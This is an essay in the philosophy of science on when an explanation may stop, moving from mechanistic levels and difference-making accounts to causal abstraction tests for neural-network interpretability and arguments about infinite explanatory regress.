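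Craver and Bechtel (2007) note in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that an inquiry may also end because the investigators lack the tools to go further, and that few decompositions extend beyond a small number of levels. Investigators without the right instrument may still want to know more, so stopping for this reason doesn't show whether the explanation is good enough. Physics may also impose a limit. According to Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, quantum theory gives some reason to think that below a certain scale there are no distinct objects to serve as parts. The scale may vary from one phenomenon to another.

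### Levels and the test of relevance

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into about six levels, from societies down to elementary particles. If all of nature had the same levels, it would make sense to ask at which one every explanation should end. Carl Craver, one of the new mechanists, rejects this picture. On his account, one thing is at a lower level than another only if the first is a working part of the second. The sodium channel is a level below depolarization because it helps produce depolarization. The levels inside a star do not correspond to those inside a starfish, and how many levels either has is an empirical question.

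What counts as a working part also depends on the behaviour in question. Someone who explains how a heart pumps blood may pick out different parts from someone who explains the sounds it makes. Craver therefore needed a way to tell which parts are relevant to a given behaviour, and in 2007 he proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part of a system is a component in the mechanism for some behaviour if both of these hold:

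- Some intervention on the part changes the behaviour of the whole.
- Some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does.

An adding circuit in a calculator passes the test. Cutting one of its wires makes the calculator give wrong sums, and entering different digits changes the voltages in the circuit. The battery passes only half of the test, because the calculator stops adding without it but the battery's voltage is practically the same whatever the sum. The test reflects what experimenters do. Craver and Bechtel describe how neuroscientists damage or stimulate a part of the brain and observe the effect on behaviour, or give a person a task and observe which parts of the brain become active.

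Failing the test does not prove that something is irrelevant. Povich and Craver give the example of the walls around the pistons in a car engine, which do not change while the engine runs. A redundant part can fail in the opposite way, because when an experimenter removes it, another part takes over.

A deeper problem is that nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do, so the second condition does not describe an ordinary experiment on cause and effect. Several philosophers, including Craver, now treat the test as evidence for a simpler claim, that the part lies on a causal path between the mechanism's input and its output. On this view, "intervening on the whole" just means changing the input, as when someone enters different digits.

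### Questions and reasons

Bas van Fraassen gave a more general argument for tying explanation to people's interests. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he proposed that an explanation answers a why-question, which asks why one thing is the case rather than certain alternatives. For example, someone who enters 7 + 5 into a calculator might ask why it shows 12 rather than some other number.

- It shows 12 rather than 2 because the sum carries a one into the tens column.
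- It shows 12 rather than a blank screen because the battery works.
- It shows 12 rather than C, which is how programmers write twelve in base sixteen, because its designers chose decimal notation.

The question also includes a standard for what kind of answer is relevant. An electrician and an arithmetic teacher could ask about the 12 in the same words and want different answers. On this theory, the 12 has no single explanation, and an answer is long enough once it favours the actual outcome over the alternatives in the way the questioner had in mind.

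Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on relevance. On his account, an astrologer could ask why President Kennedy died on the day he did, treat the positions of the planets as relevant, and get an explanation. Someone's interests can only select among explanations that are already good.

Ludwig Wittgenstein is the other philosopher people often cite for the idea that explanations stop. At the start of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a shopkeeper receives a slip of paper marked "five red apples". He opens a drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and counts to five, taking out an apple at each number. Wittgenstein asks how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five", and replies that the man acts as described and that "explanations come to an end somewhere". He later adds that a person who has run out of reasons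 for following a rule in a certain way can say only that this is what they do.

Wittgenstein's example of the shopkeeper is about justification. The shopkeeper may have no further reason for counting as he does, but a neuroscientist can still ask how his brain does it. So even if reasons run out in practice, that does not show that an explanation of a mechanism may stop at the same place.

### Four models of one nerve cell

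In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have not said what separates a good explanation from a bad one. She compares four models of the fact that a nerve cell releases neurotransmitters if and only if it is exposed to them. All four describe organised parts that change over time and lead from the right input to the right output.

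- The textbook model describes receptors, channels and ions, much as above.
- A second model mentions a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the binding of neurotransmitters but has no effect on what follows. This model mistakes a correlation for a cause.
- Another cuts the cell into four lengths. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitters of its own.
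- The last model tracks every atom.

The model with four quarters contains no false statements and has the causes in the right order, yet nobody would publish it. Franklin-Hall calls the problem of ruling it out the carving problem. Craver's test does not solve this problem, because altering any quarter in the right way changes the cell's behaviour, and exposing the whole cell to neurotransmitters changes every quarter.

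The test has the same problem with the small exclusive-or network described earlier, which has two explanations, one using count and carry and the other using OR and AND. Removing the carry on the input (1, 1) changes the output, and changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes the carry. The same is true of AND, so both lists pass the test, and it gives no reason to prefer one.

Franklin-Hall also considers the idea that genuine parts have stable properties. If a little stability is enough, the quarters of a cell qualify. If the best parts are the most stable ones, the explanation has to be in terms of basic physics, since proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. An intermediate standard would require a part to be stable wherever the cell's behaviour is stable. The quarters meet this standard too, because only the properties that matter to the behaviour need to be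 stable, and a quarter keeps those for as long as the cell keeps working.

The model with every atom raises the question of how deep an explanation should go. New mechanists usually recommend explaining a system by its immediate parts and leaving the workings of those parts to separate explanations. Franklin-Hall points out that they also reject explanations that treat the system as a black box, because these leave out what is inside. If opening the box improves an explanation, it is hard to see why opening the boxes inside it would not improve the explanation further. An opponent could say that the best explanation is always in terms of fundamental physics, and that textbooks leave it out only because nobody could follow it.

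One could answer that good parts are those competent scientists use. Franklin-Hall compares this with defining a species as whatever group taxonomists recognise as one. That definition may pick out the right groups, but it does not explain what makes them right.

### Replies, and when more detail helps

One reply to the carving problem draws on Herbert Simon's idea that many systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Simon imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted. Tempus has to start the whole watch again each time, while Hora, who first builds stable sub-assemblies, loses only the one he is working on. Simon concluded that evolved systems are likely to consist of stable parts like Hora's.

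This gives a reason to prefer channels to quarters. A channel is a single molecule held together by strong bonds, whereas the border between two quarters runs through continuous membrane and fluid. However, strength of interaction does not show which parts matter to a particular behaviour, as Craver himself has argued. Povich and Craver also accept that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no such intermediate parts. Artificial networks may be like this. In a standard layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, so the wiring alone often doesn't indicate where to divide the network.

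Craver and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that an explanation needs some detail about the inside of a mechanism, and that further detail improves it only if it is relevant. A complete explanation would include all and only the relevant parts, activities and organisation. Critics had accused the new mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better, which Craver denies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He and Kaplan specify what is to be explained as a contrast, much as van Fraassen did. If the question is why a cell released neurotransmitters rather than not releasing them, the state of its channels is relevant and the exact position of each ion usually is not.

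This removes much useless detail, but it does not obviously keep the explanation from extending to ever lower levels. If the opening of a channel is relevant, the charges that open it seem relevant too, and so does whatever makes charges repel. Craver and Kaplan can say that a scientist need not include all of this to have a good explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats "complete enough" as a practical matter. But the practical purpose justifies a short explanation without showing that a longer one would be no better. Showing that would require an argument that the finer details make no difference to the behaviour at all.

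### Interpretability as mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow from the philosophy of mechanisms to define it. In their definition, the field seeks explanations that meet four conditions:

- They are model-level, which means that they concern the network itself and not the software around it, such as the tools a chatbot can use.
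- They are ontic, which means that they refer to things that are really in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- They are causal-mechanistic, which means that they trace the steps from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- They are falsifiable, so evidence could count against them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations. For the exclusive-or network, a table of the four inputs and their outputs is behaviourally faithful, but it predicts nothing about the middle layer.

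Count and carry predict the middle layer exactly for all four inputs, and so do OR and AND. By this definition, both explanations are perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, is unique. That can be true here only if the two lists are the same explanation in different notations or some further standard excludes one of them.

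They give the investigator's purposes a limited role. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A coarse explanation can be enough for steering a model roughly, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a finer one. They add that people must choose how to measure precision. These choices need not make the explanation a matter of taste, because once a researcher has said how closely the predicted activations should match the real ones, measurement can show whether they do.

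Unlike neurobiologists, who work downwards and stop before they reach physics, interpretability researchers start with the complete list of arithmetic operations. Their explanations stop at a higher level than that list, so they cannot justify their choice of units by saying that no finer detail is available.

### Neurons, attention heads and features

The field has changed its units several times in a few years, so it is a good test of whether agreement among researchers makes a stopping point legitimate.

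In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of a network that classifies images. Much of their analysis treated single neurons as meaningful parts. They found neurons that respond to curves, for instance, and traced how the network builds a car detector from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. They also found a polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars but still passes Craver's test.

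For language models, many researchers turned to attention heads. A head computes how much information to take from each earlier position in a text and adds the result to the current position. The architecture separates the heads, and in 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer's output can be treated as the sum of its heads' contributions. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues used heads to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the main parts of the mechanism that produces "Mary". When they removed the heads that copy the name to the output, other heads largely took over. Such redundancy can make Craver's test misleading, since someone who removed only the original heads might conclude that they did little.

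Since about 2023, many researchers have preferred features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that the important variables in a network are generally not neurons or parameters. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to postulate before they could find them. Researchers disagree about whether features are the right units.

The move from neurons to features counts against the idea that agreement is enough. Researchers kept asking much the same question about how networks work, but gave up on single neurons because many of them were a poor answer to it. Machamer and colleagues describe a similar case in biology, where an early account of protein synthesis relied mainly on shapes that fit together, until biologists replaced it with one based mainly on weak chemical bonds. The earlier biologists had accepted the fitting of shapes as a basic activity, but it was the wrong one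 for explaining how amino acids are put in order.

Attention heads are better evidence for the view. Researchers still use them to explain how information moves between positions in a text, even if they use features to explain what the information is. Two sets of units can both be legitimate when researchers use them to answer different questions. But each set is legitimate because it leads to correct answers, and a field can agree on units that lead to incorrect ones.

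Agreement can also come from a shared tool. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. If a hundred labs train sparse autoencoders and all describe their models in terms of sparse directions, the method explains much of that agreement, whatever the models are like inside.

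## The view that explanation ends where further detail makes no difference

A calculator's circuits treat any voltage within a certain range as a 1. If a wire in the adding circuit is at 4.9 volts instead of 5.1, both within that range, the display still shows 12. Someone explaining why it shows 12 can leave out the exact voltages because differences within the range don't affect the display, not merely because people in their field usually leave them out.

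Some philosophers use this observation as a criterion for where explanations may stop. An explanation can leave out a detail if changing it would not change the behaviour being explained. What counts as a relevant detail still depends partly on people's interests, because people choose which behaviour to explain. For example, someone who wants to know how much heat the calculator gives off needs the exact voltages. But once they have chosen the behaviour, which details matter is a question of fact.

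### Interventions and what-if questions

James Woodward's interventionism is a theory of what it is to make a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents it as the view that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention on C may change E only through C. Someone who enters a new digit by hitting the key with a hammer has not intervened properly on the digit, because the blow might change the display by breaking it.

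A person explains why E has the value it has by giving the actual value of C and a rule for how E depends on C. The rule must also specify how E would have differed if C had been different. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills fail this requirement as an explanation because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

An explanation is deeper when it answers more of these what-if questions. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground as v = gt. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper because it also lets us calculate how the speed would differ if the earth were heavier or the body much higher up.

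Critics of Woodward, including Franklin-Hall, have argued that this standard always favours the lowest level. A description of every atom in the calculator answers all the questions that a description of its digits answers, and many more.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, introduced the idea of conditional irrelevance, which gives a reason to stop higher up. Suppose that a few higher-level variables and many lower-level ones both bear on some behaviour E. The lower-level variables are irrelevant to E, given the higher-level ones, if all of these hold:

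- Some changes to the higher-level variables would change E.
- Some changes to the lower-level variables would change E.
- Once someone fixes the higher-level variables, no change to the lower-level ones that is compatible with those fixed values would change E.

In the calculator, a large enough change in a voltage turns a 1 into a 0 and may change the display. But voltage changes that leave all the digits the same don't affect the display. Because the voltages affect the display only through the digits, an explanation in terms of digits already includes everything about the voltages that matters to why the display shows 12.

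Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, applies the idea to fluids. The Navier-Stokes equations describe a fluid by its velocity, pressure and density. Given those, further facts about the molecules make no difference to much of the fluid's large-scale behaviour. The equations do need one kind of information from the molecular level, the values of quantities such as viscosity (resistance to flowing). Other higher-level theories work for only some behaviour. The classical statistical theory of thin gases accounts for many of their properties but gets their specific heats wrong, and correcting these requires quantum mechanics. Woodward concludes that a higher level's independence is a matter of degree and depends on what someone wants to explain.

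As he points out, the definition gives no method for finding suitable higher-level variables. It also allows empty ones. In the small exclusive-or network described earlier, the variable "exactly one input is on" makes every other fact about the inputs irrelevant to the output, but it only restates exclusive-or.

### Red or scarlet

Conditionally irrelevant details can be left out of an explanation, and some philosophers make the stronger claim that including them makes it worse. In 1992 Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo held that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused her to peck, since she would have pecked at any shade of red. He called a cause proportional to its effect if it is neither too specific nor too general. The target's having a colour would be too general, because Sophie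 doesn't peck at blue targets.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that overly specific causal claims can still be true. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 whether X is 3 or 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because a value of 22 would have had the same effect.

In *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021), Woodward accepts this objection and distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim may assert a dependence that does not exist, as "some colour or other" does, or omit one that exists, as "scarlet" does by leaving out how Sophie would respond to other shades of red. A claim with the second fault is true but less informative than it could be, and the fault comes in degrees.

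On this version, detail is not a fault in itself. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook made for 20 pounds. By Yablo's requirement, it is better to say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. But a table of what would happen at every weight, to the nearest ounce, contains nothing false and omits nothing. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that Woodward now holds that proportionality permits coarse variables but does not require them.

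Philosophers still dispute whether extra detail can make an explanation worse. In Hilary Putnam's example, a square peg will not fit into a round hole. An account of every particle in the peg and the board entails that it won't fit, but hides the fact that any rigid peg of that shape and size would also fail. Sober replied in 1999 that the worst one can say of extra detail is that it "explains too much". He thought, for instance, that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that any one carcinogen accounts for only some of the cases. This is an objection to naming a single carcinogen, but not to a complete account of all of them.

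A preference for general causes also has a problem. Sophie would peck if she saw a red target, but also if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electric current. A cause that covers all four possibilities is more general than "red", but nobody would call it a better explanation. One response is to admit only natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. That may be right, but it adds a requirement that does not come from the idea of making a difference.

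### Strevens's procedure

Michael Strevens starts from the most detailed causal story that physics could give of an event. This story is a set of premises that entail that the event happened, by reasoning that follows the causal process. He removes every premise the entailment doesn't need and replaces others with weaker ones that are still sufficient. The remaining premises describe what made a difference.

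Suppose a grey stone weighing 412 grams hits a window at 20 metres per second, near the left edge, and the window breaks. An explanation of why it broke can leave out the stone's colour and the place of impact, and can replace the exact weight and speed with "heavy and fast enough to break this pane". This description still entails that the window broke, but not what pattern the cracks made. An explanation of the pattern would have to include the place of impact.

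The procedure also accounts for false statements in good scientific models. Under Boyle's law, a gas's pressure at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Some models of the law include the false assumption that molecules never collide. According to Strevens, in *Depth*, collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law, so the assumption doesn't misrepresent anything that matters to the explanation.

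Without a limit, the weakening would go too far. A sonic boom can also break a window, and "either a stone hit it or a sonic boom did" still entails that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires an explanation to be cohesive, meaning that the processes it groups together must be very similar by the standards of fundamental physics. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Depth* describes the resulting explanation as the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

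This limit has awkward consequences. Biologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. The equations apply both to lions and zebras and to spiders and flies, even though the two pairs have little in common physically. On Strevens's account, an explanation that uses the equations is shallow when it stands alone, but he allows biologists to take the physical details for granted. Angela Potochnik has objected that the scientists who use the equations seem happy with them. It is also unclear whether physics provides a principled way to decide which processes are neighbours.

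### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks start, as Strevens does, with a complete description and have to decide what to remove. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that removing detail inevitably sacrifices accuracy. In a passage quoted in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, she says that an explanation with perfect fidelity to a model would be the model itself. According to the theory of causal abstraction, however, a simpler algorithm can omit most of a network and still be exactly right about the variables it includes.

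Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this with two maps. One map, τ, translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

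A researcher gets the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm.

In the simplest case, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show that any such simplification consists of dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They compare merging values to replacing "crimson" with "red" in Yablo's example.

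Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but set some of its variables to the values those variables take on another input, the source. They make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree.

One of the networks in *Causal Abstraction* finds the larger of two positive numbers:

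a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z = ½(a + b + c)

For 5 and 3, the middle layer is a = 2, b = 0 and c = 8, so z is 5. Geiger and colleagues present an algorithm as a correct abstraction of this network. In it, a and b together record whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the output is x₁ if so and x₂ if not. The algorithm matches the network on every ordinary run, but it can fail when a and b are replaced with their values from another run. With 3 and 5 as the base and 5 and 3 as the source, the algorithm outputs x₁, which is 3. The network has a = 2, b = 0 and c = 8, so it outputs 5. The algorithm is therefore not a correct abstraction, because the network also uses the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂.

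An algorithm that does pass computes the absolute difference D between the two numbers and outputs ½(D + x₁ + x₂). On the same swap it gives ½(2 + 8) = 5. Its output matches the network's on every swap of a and b because a and b affect z only through their sum. Once D is fixed, which of the two neurons is positive doesn't matter, so an explanation of the output can leave that out.

### Two swaps on the exclusive-or network

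The exclusive-or network outputs y = h₁ − 2h₂. The input (1, 0) puts its middle layer in the state (1, 0), and the input (1, 1) puts it in the state (2, 1). On one reading the network computes OR − AND, and on the other it computes the count minus twice the carry. Here the input (1, 0) is the base and the input (1, 1) is the source.

A researcher who accepts the first reading takes AND from the source and inserts it into the base run. In the algorithm, OR stays at 1 and AND becomes 1. In the network, this adds the direction (1, 1) to the state. A researcher who accepts the second reading inserts the carry instead. In the algorithm, the count stays at 1 and the carry becomes 1. In the network, h₂ becomes 1 and h₁ doesn't change.

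| Inserted variable | Variable left alone | Algorithm's output | New state of the network | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND = 1 | OR = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | (2, 1) | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |
| carry = 1 | count = 1 | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 | (1, 1) | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 |

As with the ablations described earlier, each reading correctly predicts the result of its own intervention. If the output unit applies a final ReLU, the −1 becomes 0, and the algorithm needs the same last step. AND and the carry have the same value on all four inputs, but inserting one gives a different result from inserting the other because the researcher holds OR fixed in the first case and the count in the second. A variable's effect therefore depends partly on which other variables are on the list.

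No other choice of inputs would distinguish the readings. Each pair of variables can be computed from the two neurons, and the neurons from the pair, since OR is h₁ − h₂ and AND is h₂. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such reversible translation meets the causal criterion, and they regard the results as equivalent descriptions of one causal system. Both lists also omit which input was on when only one was. So the criterion determines how much detail an explanation of this network needs, but not how to divide that detail into parts.

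The test does exclude some algorithms. One that stores the first input in the middle layer fails, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) put that layer in the same state, so no map could recover the first input from that state.

### Whether any network matches any algorithm

In these examples the map was simple, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions. Their maps turn each layer's activations into new coordinates by a reversible function. A researcher swaps some of the coordinates and then converts the result back into activations. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running the system on other inputs, possibly with swaps of their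 own. It assumes the following:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network performs the task correctly.

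The assumptions about distinct activations and reachable outputs make the result possible. If each input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. If every output is reachable, the map can also convert altered variables back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts, so the map does the computing that the researcher credits to the network.

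The theorem doesn't apply to the exclusive-or network because two of its inputs produce the same state, but it may apply to large language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely give every input a distinct state when their weights are random. Their proof ignores the rounding of numbers in real computers.

Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. In one task, the input is four short lists of numbers, and the right answer is "yes" if the first two lists match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. Sutter and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on this task and tested several algorithms, including one that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, which here rotate the axes of the activation space, the accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially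 in the third layer. A researcher could have taken that drop as a discovery about where the network stores the two equalities. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80 per cent even for an untrained network with random weights.

One algorithm, which copies the first list into the middle of the network, did not match. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small, since the information still seemed to be in the network.

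Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step, including before training.

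These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. When a powerful map gives perfect accuracy on a network that can't do the task, that accuracy is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The problem does not arise in this form if maps must be linear, as Sutter and colleagues agree. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became accurate only as the model learned the task, as one would hope if the method detects something in the model. But there is evidence that networks encode some properties non-linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps could miss these properties, while researchers who allow non-linear maps have no principled way to say how complex is too complex.

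Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may also compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Researchers can use linear maps if they have reason to think the network encodes the relevant properties linearly. Otherwise they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

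Researchers can also require a map to work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names. This requirement removes some spurious matches but not all, because in the main experiments the maps worked on new examples even for untrained networks.

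A restriction on the map can also determine which list of parts passes. For the exclusive-or network, both readings pass if any reversible linear map is allowed. If only rotations are allowed, as in the linear experiments of Sutter and colleagues, count and carry pass because they are the two neurons. OR and AND fail because a rotation keeps axes at right angles, and the direction in which only OR changes, (1, 0), is 45 degrees from the direction in which only AND changes, (1, 1). Someone who prefers count and carry for this reason needs to argue that a network's parts must lie at right angles, and superposition, if it occurs, is a reason to doubt that.

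So the limit on maps determines which variables an explanation may use, as naturalness does in the debate over Yablo's pigeon and cohesion does in Strevens's procedure. People must settle that before they can ask which details make no difference.

### Causal relevance and causal role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has good tools for observing networks but no general account of what the observations prove. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and asking how much each result depends on the measurement method. They also distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If removing a component changes the behaviour, the component is relevant, but the change may fit several accounts of what the component does.

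For example, when experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts the song only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so its effect does not show what the region itself contributes. In language models, later components make up for a missing attention head to a degree that varies with the input.

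Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation they think a component performs and then look for an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. In their example, neurons on both sides of a mouse's brain are active before a planned movement. Each side might keep up this activity by itself, the two sides might back each other up, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. This supported the second possibility, that either side can keep up the activity and restore it in the other.

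No such experiment can separate the two readings of the exclusive-or network, so evidence for either one would have to come from outside it. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, the best place to end the explanation is the algorithm, not the particular components.

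## The view that no last level is needed

Nobody knows whether the series of explanations that runs from a calculator's arithmetic down through its gates and transistors ever ends. Some philosophers think it doesn't have to, because each level can explain the one above it even if there is always another below. Their opponents think an endless series would leave everything in it unexplained.

### What makes a regress vicious

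An endless series is not a fault in itself. Every whole number has a successor, and few people see a problem in that. Similarly, someone can form the set whose only member is Socrates, then the set whose only member is that set, and so on. Each set depends on its member, so every set in the series depends on Socrates, and the series is endless only in the direction away from him.

A regress is sometimes a symptom of a contradiction. On one version of Plato's theory of Forms, large things are large because they share in a single Form, Largeness, which is itself large and is distinct from everything that shares in it. The large things and Largeness then have something in common, so they must share in a second Form, then a third, and so on. But the theory already contradicts itself with the first Form, because Largeness is large and so must share in Largeness, which makes it distinct from itself.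 Daniel Nolan argued in 2001 that the regress and the contradiction reveal the same defect.

A regress can also fail to answer the question that started it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Suppose someone asks what it is for a ball to be red and is told that the ball is bound to the property of redness. Being bound to something is another way for a thing to be, so the question comes up again. Someone who doesn't understand what it is for a thing to be some way won't learn it from any answer in this series. But someone who already understands that, and only wants to know what makes "the ball is red" true, can ignore the series, because one fact about the ball makes all the descriptions true. The same regress can therefore be vicious for one question and harmless for another. Ryle's chess player and Carroll's Tortoise are worse off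 than either questioner, because they can't act until they finish an endless series.

The mildest complaint is that an infinite regress is extravagant. Nolan's example is the story that the earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on without end. The story is consistent, and if space is infinite there is room for all the turtles. Nolan objects that there are too many of them, since he thinks two turtles are worse than one and infinitely many are worse still. David Lewis held that a theory should postulate few kinds of thing, but that the number of things of each kind doesn't matter, so a second turtle would not count against the theory. Even if Nolan is right, extravagance is only a reason to doubt that a theory is true, and the theory's merits can outweigh it.

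### The borrowing argument

The main argument for a last level compares dependence to borrowing. Suppose Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig. If the chain is finite, the last lender ends up a bag short. If the chain is endless, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody is a bag short, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere.

Leibniz argued in this way about existence. A composite thing gets its reality from its parts, so if every part is composite too, there is no reality for anything to get. Jonathan Schaffer wrote in 2010 that in such a world being would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved". Kelly Trogdon's version from 2018, which Ioannou (2025), in *Source of Reality/Causal Capacity*, sets out, concerns the ability to cause things. It has three premises:

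- Anything that is not fundamental and can cause things inherits this ability from whatever grounds it.
- If a thing inherits an ability, the ability has a source that did not inherit it.
- Such a source is fundamental and fully grounds the thing.

On this argument, if a gate in a calculator can change a voltage, something fundamental must ultimately give it the ability to do so.

The comparison with sugar makes the argument look stronger than it is. An endless chain of sugar loans is puzzling because each lender loses what the borrower gains. Transistors lose nothing when they make up a gate, so no level loses anything even in a finite chain. The argument then rests on the claim that whatever a thing has from something else must have started somewhere, which critics deny.

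Ricki Bliss argued in 2013 that a thing which exists on some condition still exists if the condition is met. In an endless series, every condition is met. The series does not explain why anything exists at all, but she thinks it was never supposed to. Graham Priest illustrated the point with an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active if and only if the one before it is active. Either all of them are active or none are, and both possibilities are consistent. If all are active, each is active because the one before it is, but nothing in the row explains why all are active rather than none.

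Bliss holds that each member of an endless series is explained, though the whole series may not be. Ross Cameron is less sure that the members are explained. In 2008 he gave a modest argument for a last level. If there is one, a single collection of things explains everything else, and this unified explanation is better than the infinitely many separate ones an endless series offers. He took this as evidence that the actual world has a last level, but accepted that endless series are possible. In 2022 he distinguished what makes something the case from what explains it. Given this distinction, something might fully determine each member of an endless series even if nobody could explain why any member is as it is. For Cameron, this lack of explanation does not show that the series is impossible.

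Ioannou grants that reality or causal ability needs a source but denies that the source has to be at the bottom level. A sculptor who makes a statue might be its source, even if the statue's parts have smaller parts without end. This could stop the regress, but it replaces an explanation by parts with a causal history, which answers a different question.

### Whether explaining every member explains the series

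Bliss and Priest concede that an endless series leaves something about the whole unexplained. Cleanthes, a character in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), denies this. He says that someone who had been shown the cause of each of twenty particles would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of the whole twenty. Philosophers have drawn from this the principle that explaining every member of a collection explains the collection. It is called the Hume-Edwards principle, after Hume and the twentieth-century philosopher Paul Edwards.

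The principle is less convincing when the members explain one another. Pruss (2022), in *A cosmological argument from the Hume-Edwards Principle*, describes a cannon that fires at exactly noon. The ball's state half a minute after noon explains its state at one minute past, a still earlier state explains that one, and so on, without ever reaching noon. Every state after noon is therefore explained by another state after noon. By the principle, the ball's flight explains itself, without any reference to the cannon.

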